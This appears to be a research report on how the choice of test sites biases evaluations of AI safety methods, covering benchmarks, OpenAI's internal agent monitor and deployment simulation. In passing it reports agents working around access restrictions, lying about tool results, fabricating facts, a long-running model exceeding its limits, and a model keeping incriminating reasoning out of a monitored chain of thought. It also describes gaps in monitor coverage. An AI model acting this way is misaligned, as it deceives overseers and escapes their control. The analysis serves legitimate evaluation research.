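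The recorded characteristics of patients may not reveal such differences. In two trials of the blood-thinning drug warfarin, patients had different heart rhythms but their recorded characteristics were otherwise fairly similar. Bleeding inside the skull was 19 times as common in one trial as in the other, even after researchers adjusted for the recorded differences. Rothwell concludes that knowing how patients came to be in a trial is often more useful than having a list of their characteristics, and Allcott's household records also support this conclusion.

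More recent studies suggest that the gap between trials and practice is not fixed. *Effectiveness of Transcarotid vs Transfemoral Carotid Stenting for Stroke Prevention* examined stenting, an alternative to the operation in which doctors hold the artery open with a small tube, and found higher risks of stroke and death among Medicare patients than many trials had reported. Doctors in those trials had to pass strict tests of competence, and often had to carry out supervised procedures before enrolling anyone. *Procedural Risks of Carotid Intervention in 19,000 Patients* found that death rates after the older operation were broadly similar to those in trials, at 0.1% for patients without symptoms and 0.2% for those with them. But 3.3% of patients with symptoms died after receiving a stent, a higher rate than in any of the five trials used for comparison, though it is based on only 10 deaths.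 Everyday results may move closer to trial results as doctors gain experience with a procedure, in which case the bias would be worst when a method is new.

### A reading programme that would have looked worse

In education, researchers have measured a bias in the opposite direction. Most large evaluations of American education programmes don't choose their sites at random, according to *Testing Different Methods of Improving the External Validity of Impact Evaluations* (2010), a project description from the US Department of Education's Institute of Education Sciences. In *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly* (2016), Bell, Olsen and colleagues calculated how choosing sites this way would have biased a study of Reading First, a federal reading programme.

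The researchers could measure the bias because data on Reading First existed for ordinary school districts as well as for those that take part in research. *Assessing Methods to Reduce the External Validity Bias* describes the data as covering every district in nine states. The researchers used a method that Bell, Orr and colleagues (2012) had outlined in *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively*. They first estimated the programme's effect across all the districts. They then estimated it in only the districts from a different education study, which had not chosen its districts at random. The difference between the two estimates is the bias that would have resulted from evaluating Reading First only in those districts.

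Using the lists from 11 such studies, Bell and colleagues found that estimates from the districts researchers usually study would have understated the programme's effect by 0.10 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a pupil that far above the middle outscores 54% of the others. Bell and colleagues call the bias substantial by several benchmarks.

Districts that host research may already have had other help with reading, leaving the programme less to add, as in the earlier example of operators who already catch most failures without a monitor. The result doesn't establish whether this is the reason. The figure applies only to this programme in these districts. If another programme depended on well-trained teachers or good records, the same 11 lists might make it look better than it is.

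### When publication bias looks like site selection

A large gap between early research and later practice can have little to do with which sites were chosen. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studied nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reworded letter. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The average was 1.4 points across all the trials run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test such ideas for governments.

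DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between academic and government results to selective publication, made worse by small trials, and most of the remainder to differences in the nudges themselves. That leaves little of the gap to be explained by academics having found unusually receptive partners. For example, suppose a nudge adds 1.4 points everywhere and a small trial has a standard error of 3 points. The trial's result will be statistically significant only if it comes out at about 6 points or more. If journals publish only significant successes, readers will see effects of at least 6 points, even though no site is more receptive than another.

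*Scaling Nudges* (2025) analysed 123 nudge trials and two large trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. Nudges had less effect on people with little motivation than on people with moderately high motivation, which is the kind of difference between populations that can cause site selection bias. They also had less effect when researchers measured outcomes broadly, which is unrelated to where a trial takes place. For example, a reminder from one pharmacy might bring in people who would otherwise have been vaccinated at another, so counting vaccinations only at the first pharmacy would overstate the gain. Both findings help explain the gap between academic and government trials, so it remains unknown how much of the gap comes from site selection.

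The energy and reading studies are better evidence because they avoid selective publication. Allcott had results from all 111 trials, and Bell and colleagues had data from districts that no evaluator had picked.

### What carries over to AI safety methods

These studies show that the choice of sites can distort a result enough to change a decision, and that testing at favoured sites may overstate or understate a method's value. None of them tested an AI safety method, however. A buyer of an AI monitor has good reason to ask how the vendor chose its test sites, but no basis for marking down the vendor's results by a third because the energy forecasts were too high by that much.

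The size of the bias depends on how much a method's effect varies between sites, and that variation could be very different for monitors than for Opower's letters. Opower sent nearly the same letter to everyone, whereas firms choose their own alert settings and give the alerts to staff of very different ability. Monitors are more like surgery in this respect, which suggests that their effects might vary more. But a monitor that blocks harmful actions automatically, with the same settings everywhere, would depend much less on the operator. Trials of AI tools in medicine, covered in a later section, are a closer comparison.

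Measuring the bias for an AI monitor would also require data from firms that had never hosted a test. Wennberg and colleagues could count deaths at 2,613 hospitals outside the trials because Medicare had records of the operations. An evaluator would need a comparable record of the harmful actions by AI agents that monitors missed, including at firms where nobody was looking for such actions.

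## Where are AI safety methods tested today?

Most evidence about AI safety methods comes from fixed sets of test cases, from AI developers' own products and offices, and from organisations that agreed to take part in a test. None of these is a random sample of the places where people use AI, and no published study appears to have tested a safety method across one. The table shows whom each source covers and which features of a well-studied site it has (prior research, experienced operators or a cooperative organisation).

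| Setting | Who is included | Who is left out | Features of a well-studied site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmarks | Models responding to prepared test cases | Operators, real users and the staff who read alerts | Prior research |
| Developers' consumer traffic | People who use the developer's own apps | Users of other developers' apps, and much of what business customers build | Prior research and cooperation; users range from beginners to experts |
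| Developers' internal use | The developer's employees | Everyone else | All three |
| Partner organisations | Organisations that agree to host a test | Those that refuse, and those that nobody asks | Cooperation; the other two vary |
| Outside evaluators admitted by consent | Products whose developers let evaluators in | Products whose developers don't | Cooperation, often with the other two |

Some partners, such as the Kenyan clinics described in a later section, are not technology companies, but every partner has agreed to give researchers access.

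### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI models under the same conditions. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% test only risks their designers defined in advance, such as known types of toxic text, and that 79% score safety only as pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity. About two-thirds test a single exchange with the model, whereas an AI agent may take many steps to complete a task. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

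Just five of the benchmarks cover a group of well-documented problems that includes worse performance on unfamiliar data and greater harm to vulnerable people. A move from one site to another could easily expose these problems.

A benchmark also lacks most of what makes up a site, since it has no operator and no real users. To say anything about a particular deployment, an evaluator has to add information about the requests that people make there. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple calculation:

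estimated frequency of failures = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests that are harmful

In one example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 were about self-harm. Multiplying the 2.2% failure rate by this frequency gives about one failure per 90,000 requests. If the same model ran a counselling service where 5% of requests concerned self-harm, the estimated failure rate would be 100 times higher, about one per 900 requests, even though the benchmark score would be the same.

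Even this calculation assumes that the model refuses equally often at both sites. People in distress might phrase their requests differently from the benchmark's designers, which would change the refusal rate too. Yu and colleagues also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin. That is prudent when nobody knows what a deployment will be like, but the failure rate isn't always a lower bound. A benchmark consisting entirely of attacks will produce more failures per request than a site where hardly anybody attacks the model.

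Agent benchmarks show how convenience shapes the choice of test cases. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 of these benchmarks, which measure what agents can do, not how safe they are, with the American labour market. The benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. Management work is 88% digital but makes up only 1.4% of the test cases, and legal work is 70% digital but makes up 0.3%.

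Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a preference for tasks whose instructions are easy to write and whose results are easy to check. Safety test designers have the same reasons to prefer these tasks. A test suite can show whether an agent broke a program, but deciding whether it gave a manager harmful advice about making someone redundant may take an expert and several months.

Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't broaden what a benchmark covers. WebShop, which simulates online shopping, has 12,251 tasks but covers 8.7% of the areas of work in Wang and colleagues' classification, while GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, covers 47.8% with 220 tasks.

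Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) also cite criticism that benchmarks focus narrowly on tasks in English in *Reality Check*, a position paper on AI evaluation. They think the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they can't account for how people interpret an AI system's output and act on it. A benchmark of a monitor, for example, would miss how people interpret its alerts and respond to them.

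### What developers can see of their users

Developers can study safety methods on the people who use their products. These users include beginners, whom a test in the developer's own offices would mostly miss. OpenAI's deployment simulation, covered in the next section, draws on this kind of user traffic.

New and experienced users supervise agents differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets these differences as a shift from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

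A safeguard that asks users to approve risky actions might therefore protect beginners better than experts, many of whom have switched such requests off. But the experts might respond better to a warning that something has already gone wrong. The usage data can't confirm either possibility, because they show how often people interrupt an agent but not whether they do so at the right moments.

Developers know much less about the agents that other firms build on their models. Anthropic can see each tool call, such as when an agent edits a file or sends a message. But it can't reliably link a customer's separate calls into one session, and it can't see whether anyone at the customer's firm checks the work later. In a sample of nearly a million calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. That estimate comes from Anthropic's own model and doesn't measure whether the human understood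 what the agent was doing. The several thousand small customers in the earlier monitor example would be in this less visible part of the traffic.

Outside evaluators could fill some of these gaps, but they need access. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information, as of the end of 2025, about the same 30 agents as the University of Cambridge article. It found documented third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. For 25 agents, the developers had disclosed no results from their own safety tests. When Staufer and colleagues asked the companies to correct the entries, only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

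Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the safety entries on agents that ordinary firms buy to automate their business, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. The index covers only well-known products or those from large or prominent developers, so it does not describe what smaller developers disclose.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

The OpenAI monitor mentioned earlier runs at a site with all three features of a well-studied one. According to OpenAI, as reported in IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's own models. It reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity level to anything suspicious, and alerts staff.

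The monitor covered tens of millions of agent task records in its first five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because OpenAI's staff were deliberately testing the system.

A twelve-person firm that uses similar agents can learn something from this about how they behave. OpenAI found that the agents could be too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task, especially if the wording of a request encouraged it. That tendency comes from the model and its instructions, so it could appear at a firm of any size. After one agent repeatedly tried to get past an access restriction, OpenAI revised the instructions that had encouraged this, and similar incidents became less frequent, though they didn't stop. The small firm may be unable to do the same, because it may have nobody who could trace an incident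 to its cause, and a vendor may control the instructions.

It is harder to say how well the monitor would detect problems at the small firm. At OpenAI it has access to the whole record of a session, including the agent's tool use and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Many commercial agents provide less. Among the 30 in Staufer and colleagues' index, 10 provide detailed records of actions with visible reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning, without detailed records of tool use. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who reach a usage limit. A monitor working from such partial records could miss problems that OpenAI's monitor would catch, and OpenAI's results don't show how many.

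IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI also can't yet confidently measure how many problems the monitor misses on real work in its own offices. The comparison with employees' reports doesn't show this, because employees probably report the most obvious cases. If agents cause 100 incidents, employees report the 10 most obvious, and the monitor catches those 10 and 40 others, it has flagged every reported incident but missed half of all incidents. The monitor also achieved a perfect score in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI says the test is easier than real use in several respects.

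The monitor does not cover less than 0.1% of OpenAI's traffic, mainly sessions in custom or local set-ups. Such set-ups are rare at OpenAI but could be common at firms that have assembled their systems from several vendors' products.

The small firm would also have to respond to the alerts. OpenAI's reviewers get regular practice, since about 1,000 alerts in five months is roughly seven a day. But that is at most about one alert for every 20,000 task records. At that rate, a firm whose agents complete 1,000 tasks a month would wait about 20 months for its first alert, and whoever received it might not know what to do. Most of the smallest businesses in the British survey had no formal incident response plan. The firm's alert rate may differ from OpenAI's, because many of OpenAI's alerts came from its own tests and the firm's agents would have different tools and permissions.

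OpenAI's experience is therefore good evidence that a monitor can be useful to a capable operator. The monitor found additional incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, which shows that it made a difference as well as how it performed, although OpenAI has not said how large the difference was. The evidence about the agents' behaviour applies best to the small firm. The evidence about detection applies only if the firm's monitor receives similar records, and the evidence about response hardly applies at all.

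### The range of real deployments

Surveys show that agents are deployed in many fields besides software development. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed people working on 86 agent systems that were in use or being piloted. The systems covered 26 areas of application, most commonly technology, finance and corporate services, but also others such as healthcare and retail.

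About 52% of the systems mainly served the organisation's own employees, and 40% mainly served outside customers. In separate interviews, development teams said they often deployed agents internally first, because errors there did less damage and experts were at hand to catch them. This is sensible, but it means the first records of how a safeguard performs come from the easier setting. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took no more than 10 steps before a human intervened. A safeguard that works under those limits may perform differently once the organisation loosens them.

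The teams also relied on people to judge whether an agent worked. Among respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the outputs. Of the 20 systems Pan and colleagues examined in interviews, 15 had no benchmark of their own. Teams in regulated fields lacked public data to build one from, while those with customized products needed a different test for each client. New benchmarks would therefore often be hard to build in the settings that existing ones neglect.

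This survey also has a site selection problem. Pan and colleagues recruited through conferences, an online course and professional networks, and companies' policies determined which teams could give interviews. They describe their study as a record of leading practice and caution against treating its percentages as estimates for all deployments. Firms that bought an agent and then neglected it are unlikely to have answered.

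Usage data from Anthropic, an AI developer, look quite different from the survey. Nearly half of all tool calls through its public API, which lets other companies' software use its models, were for software engineering. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The two sources differ partly because they count different things. An agent that edits 200 files in an afternoon adds 200 tool calls to Anthropic's data, and one that sends a single reminder to a patient adds one, but a survey of deployments would count each agent once. An evaluator who wants to know how a safeguard performs "in general" must first decide whether that means the typical action, user or firm.

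AI use is also uneven across countries. According to PPC Land, the 20 countries with the highest use of Claude per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45% three months earlier. Even a safeguard tested on a representative sample of today's traffic would get little testing in countries where few people use the product. Those countries may also have fewer people who know how to run the safeguard.

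The mix of uses is changing as well. Anthropic (2026) regularly reports on conversations in its consumer app and on use of its API. The Decoder reported that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic in the app in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. In a separate report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of a typical task had risen by about 25% in seven months. A sample of sites that matched the target population at the start of a long trial might no longer match it by the end.

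### When people decline to work without AI

Willingness to take part has distorted at least one trial of AI tools, though that trial measured productivity, not safety. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers and found that AI tools made their tasks take 19% longer. It began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

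By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) reports that some declined to take part, and that 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them unaided. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made developers choosier, as Ahlin's model of costly participation would predict.

For example, suppose AI cuts the time needed by 10% on each of 60 tasks and by 50% on each of another 40, for an average saving of 26%. If developers hold back half of the tasks with large savings, leaving 80 tasks in the trial, the average measured saving falls to 20%. Even perfect randomization of the remaining tasks would not correct this bias.

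In its second trial, METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, though it calls its data very weak evidence of their size. Larger savings are plausible, but METR's judgement rests partly on developers' own expectations, which it had found unreliable in its first trial. Internal validity was also a problem, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI.

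The developers' refusals probably made AI look less useful than it is, whereas refusals in Ahlin's model make a treatment look better. Refusals could bias a trial of an AI monitor in either direction. Firms that have never used a monitor might refuse to take part because they fear interruptions, and firms that already depend on one might refuse to switch it off for a randomly chosen half of their agents. If the firms that already depend on a monitor gain the most from it, a trial without them would understate the monitor's benefit.

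## How well does one AI deployment predict another?

AI developers can check forecasts that most evaluators can't, because they see how a model behaves once people are using it. OpenAI has done this for deployment simulation, in which a new model answers real messages that people sent to an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the method's forecasts with the new model's behaviour after release. Allcott asked a similar question when he used ten early trials of energy letters to forecast the results of later ones. OpenAI's forecasting problem is easier, because the old and new deployments are the same product a few months apart, with a different model.

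### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT with GPT-5.4. It draws a random sample of messages from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, deletes everything after each sampled message, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. If somebody asked GPT-5.2 for help with a tax form, GPT-5.4 receives the same request after the same earlier exchange and writes its own answer.

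An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. A grader, another OpenAI model with written instructions, then checks each reply for 20 known kinds. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that isn't done. If 30 in 100,000 simulated replies contain harassment, the forecast for harassment is 30 per 100,000.

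After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, it checked about 700,000 from the second and third weeks.

Because the draw is random, the simulation can estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use, which a test built from deliberately difficult prompts can't do. But the simulation replaces only one reply per conversation, and in real use the new model's reply would affect what the user wrote next. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

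### What the sample leaves out

A random sample represents only the list it is drawn from, and OpenAI's list has large gaps. It omits OpenAI's employees and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It omits Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history, and conversations with file attachments, which the software couldn't process. It also omits the API, the coding agent Codex, and ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organisations.

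The counts after release have the same gaps, so the comparison is fair but can't reveal an error in the missing traffic. Suppose the list covers 60% of all conversations, and that the forecast and the real rate there are both 10 per 100,000. If the real rate in the other 40% is 50 per 100,000, the overall rate is 26 per 100,000. The forecast would match the measured rate exactly, but the rate for the whole product would be 2.6 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accordingly describe their rates as most representative of the filtered traffic.

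The missing conversations probably differ from the rest. Someone with an embarrassing medical question may prefer a temporary chat, and a company that uses the API can give the model its own instructions and tools. The main results would not cover a small firm whose agents run on Codex or the API.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The forecasts covered 20 categories in each of three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), giving 60 pairs of forecast and real rates. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same at any size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7.

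To judge how good this is, Williams and colleagues compared it with two simpler forecasts. One came from challenging prompts, which are real messages that OpenAI had selected because they made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the old one.

| Test | Simulation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction for larger changes in disallowed content, three releases | 12 of 13 (92%) | Challenging prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
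| Closer to the real rate, disallowed content, GPT-5.4 | 6 of 9 | Challenging prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Closer to the real rate, all categories, GPT-5.4 | 11 of 20 | No change: 9 of 20 |
| Closer to the real rate, categories with larger changes, GPT-5.4 | 8 of 11 | No change: 3 of 11 |

The simulation predicted the direction of larger changes, meaning those of at least 1.5-fold, much better than the challenging prompts did, although 13 cases from three releases is a small sample. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where those prompts produced no unsafe answers from any of the models and so did not predict a direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7.

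On average, the simulation's forecasts scored no better than assuming no change (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an advantage). Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the later count. The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive because some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every model and others are always rare, so even a crude forecast will correlate with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change.

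The average score depends heavily on a few common categories. One is "fabricated facts", which means presenting information as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't. Its rate rose from 268 to 322 per 100,000, while the simulation had forecast 127. Without that category, the simulation would have had a better average score than assuming no change. The simulation's greatest success was also in a common category, lying about the results of tools. It forecast a rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000, and the real rate was 207, about three times what assuming no change would have predicted.

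An earlier version of the analysis made the simulation look better (p = 0.20), partly because a copying error had put the old rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 268. Williams and colleagues found and corrected the error themselves. They also improved their software after GPT-5.4's release, so they made the final forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the results.

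The simulation did better where rates changed a lot, which is where a developer most needs a forecast. But before releasing a model, the developer doesn't know which rates will change a lot, so it can't rely on the simulation only for those.

Its errors also tended to be in the more dangerous direction, and the nine largest for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates. The worst involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35, or 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

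The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour had one success, also with calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. A simulation run afterwards showed that the audit would have caught it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. According to OpenAI, the method can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

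### Different conversations or an unrealistic test?

A forecast can fail because people's conversations have changed since the sample, or because the test doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation of GPT-5.4 after its release, using conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. Call the result the repeat rate. The error in the original forecast is then a product of two ratios:

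forecast / real rate = (forecast / repeat rate) × (repeat rate / real rate)

The first ratio compares old conversations with new ones, using the same model and the same test software. The second compares the test with real use, for the same model and the same kind of conversation. If the age of the conversations were the only unrealistic part of the test, the second ratio would be 1.

The two errors can cancel. If older conversations halve the forecast and an unrealistic test doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck. Williams and colleagues found some of this cancellation, so an accurate forecast in one category does not guarantee that the simulation was realistic there.

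The largest errors came mainly from the test environment. With a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was test software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own software. They have since fixed the test software.

Only the first ratio resembles a difference between sites, and it was fairly small. That is reassuring for a developer who wants to predict next month's ChatGPT from last month's, but it is much weaker evidence about moving from ChatGPT to a hospital or a law firm, where the users, requests and tools would all change together. Even within ChatGPT, the rate of misbehaviour in the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than it did between successive models. OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions during this period, so users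 may not have caused all of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing future samples from the most recent weeks.

The second ratio matters to anyone who tests a method in a copy of a customer's systems. An evaluator could choose customers at random and still get a badly wrong answer if the copies left out something important.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Real conversations also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of records from traditional tests as tests, largely because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. According to OpenAI, it classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Many of its mistakes about real conversations involved users who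 were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

This shows that GPT-5.2 could tell the difference when asked, but not that it thought about the difference while working. Williams and colleagues therefore also had monitors read its chain of thought. In tests designed to provoke cheating or scheming, 62% to 76% of the records contained reasoning about how people would grade or oversee the work, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The model explicitly stated that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 27% of those records, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. On every measure, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

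Newer models may be better at recognizing when they are being tested. The AI news publication Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned evaluation in its chain of thought much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this made Apollo's tests much less informative.

### Forecasts from public conversations

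Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat as a public substitute. Researchers collected it in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people willing to have their anonymized conversations published. These volunteers may have avoided sensitive topics, and their conversations are two to three years old. These limitations make WildChat a useful test of what happens when evaluators have to work with a convenient sample.

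Williams and colleagues ran 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to predict how often the models would misbehave. The predictions were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold when they used recent private conversations. WildChat also predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An outsider could use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but would often pick the wrong model as the safer one.

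In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat to forecast the behaviour of five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of them. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Williams and colleagues because the models and categories differ.

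Sheahan and Carroll also report that errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with agentic use, such as lying about tools, than in the others. That is hard to reconcile with the same post's average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include those six. Eight errors that average 3.6 add up to about 29. The smallest possible error is 1, for a perfect forecast, so the two other errors add up to at least 2. The six agentic errors could then average at most (29 − 2) / 6, or 4.5, which is at most 4.5 times as large as the others.

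The 37 must therefore come from a different way of averaging, perhaps one that a few huge errors can dominate. For example, five errors of 2 and one of 200 average 35, although five of the six forecasts are good. Without a breakdown by category, 37 is not a usable estimate of how much worse WildChat does for agents. Forecasts in the six categories were also significantly worse under a second scoring method, which allows for chance in the counts of rare events, so the evidence that WildChat does worse is stronger than the evidence for how much worse.

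It would make sense for WildChat to do worse there, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting. But the real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agentic conversations are much rarer than in Codex. The comparison shows that old chats poorly predict tool use within ChatGPT, but it doesn't test how well they predict the behaviour of agents working in a company.

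Sheahan and Carroll also ran WildChat messages through 15 models from four developers and asked an OpenAI model to judge the replies. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents test conversations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. Because the other developers' private data were not available, this result shows only that two tests agree, which is weaker evidence than a forecast that matches real use.

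### Simulating agents at work

Agents are harder to simulate because what they do next depends on files, programs and networks that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools. When the agent ran a command, this model wrote a plausible result using the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

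They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's employees. A judge model saw the real and simulated endings of each session and had to pick the real one. The simulated ending fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulated endings looked realistic to one model, but comparing a forecast with later behaviour would be a stronger test. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code, so work in less orderly settings may be harder to reproduce.

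OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI cautions that this does not directly measure safety outside the company, because internal and external use differ. That caution matters for other firms because OpenAI is best placed to observe both kinds of use.

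A second reason to be careful with the 53% is that OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having a model read the agents' chain of thought, and the same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the grader no longer detects. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests, including some that don't depend on the chain of thought.

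The same weakness affects all the accuracy figures for deployment simulation, because they compare one set of grades with another. If the grader misses half of all misbehaviour both before and after release, the forecast will look perfect even though both measured rates are half the true rates. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) argued that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more concerning, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't rule this out with traditional pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

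### A model that worked for longer than its tests

Deployment simulation assumes that people will use a new model much as they used the old one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the nature of the work changed. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. The model kept trying where earlier ones would have stopped and reported back, and it sometimes acted outside the limits placed on it. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour.

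OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that tracks the whole session, since a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to review it.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

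Unlike the forecasts of misbehaviour rates, this replay tested a safety method. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to the same incidents it used for the test, so the monitor would probably do less well on unfamiliar ones. The period after access resumed provides better evidence on this point, because the work was new. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed, though it would know of any only if the monitor or a user had noticed it.

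OpenAI had the advantages of a well-studied site here, including staff who knew the model and records of earlier use, but its evaluations still missed the problem. Tests at more varied firms might also have missed it if they had all involved short tasks. Evaluators testing an agent monitor should therefore choose sites that vary in the length and kind of work, as well as in the size and skill of the organisation.

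### From rates of misbehaviour to effects of safeguards

The deployment simulation studies forecast how often a model misbehaves. Sheahan and Carroll measured these rates with OpenAI's usual safeguards running in both the simulation and real use, so even a perfect forecast can't show how much the safeguards affected the rates.

A developer could adapt the method to measure effects by sending the same past messages to the same model twice, once with the filter on and once with it off. Repeating the comparison separately for consumers, business customers and API users would show how much the filter's effect varies between deployments. A monitor that sends alerts to staff would be harder to study this way, because replaying a conversation doesn't reproduce the response of the person who reads the alert.

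Even then, the evidence would come from one developer's customers. OpenAI made all the forecasts described here about its own models, and mostly used its own models as graders. The forecasts show that one period of ChatGPT use predicts the next fairly well, but they don't measure how much results differ between organisations that run their own systems with their own staff.

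## What do trials of AI tools in clinics and hospitals show?

Trials in medicine provide evidence that forecasts about ChatGPT can't. Clinics and hospitals run AI tools with their own staff, researchers often name the sites, and people other than the developer can check outcomes such as laboratory results or repeat visits for the same illness. Some of these tools also work much like a monitor for AI agents, because they raise alerts and leave the response to a person.

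### AI Consult at Penda Health

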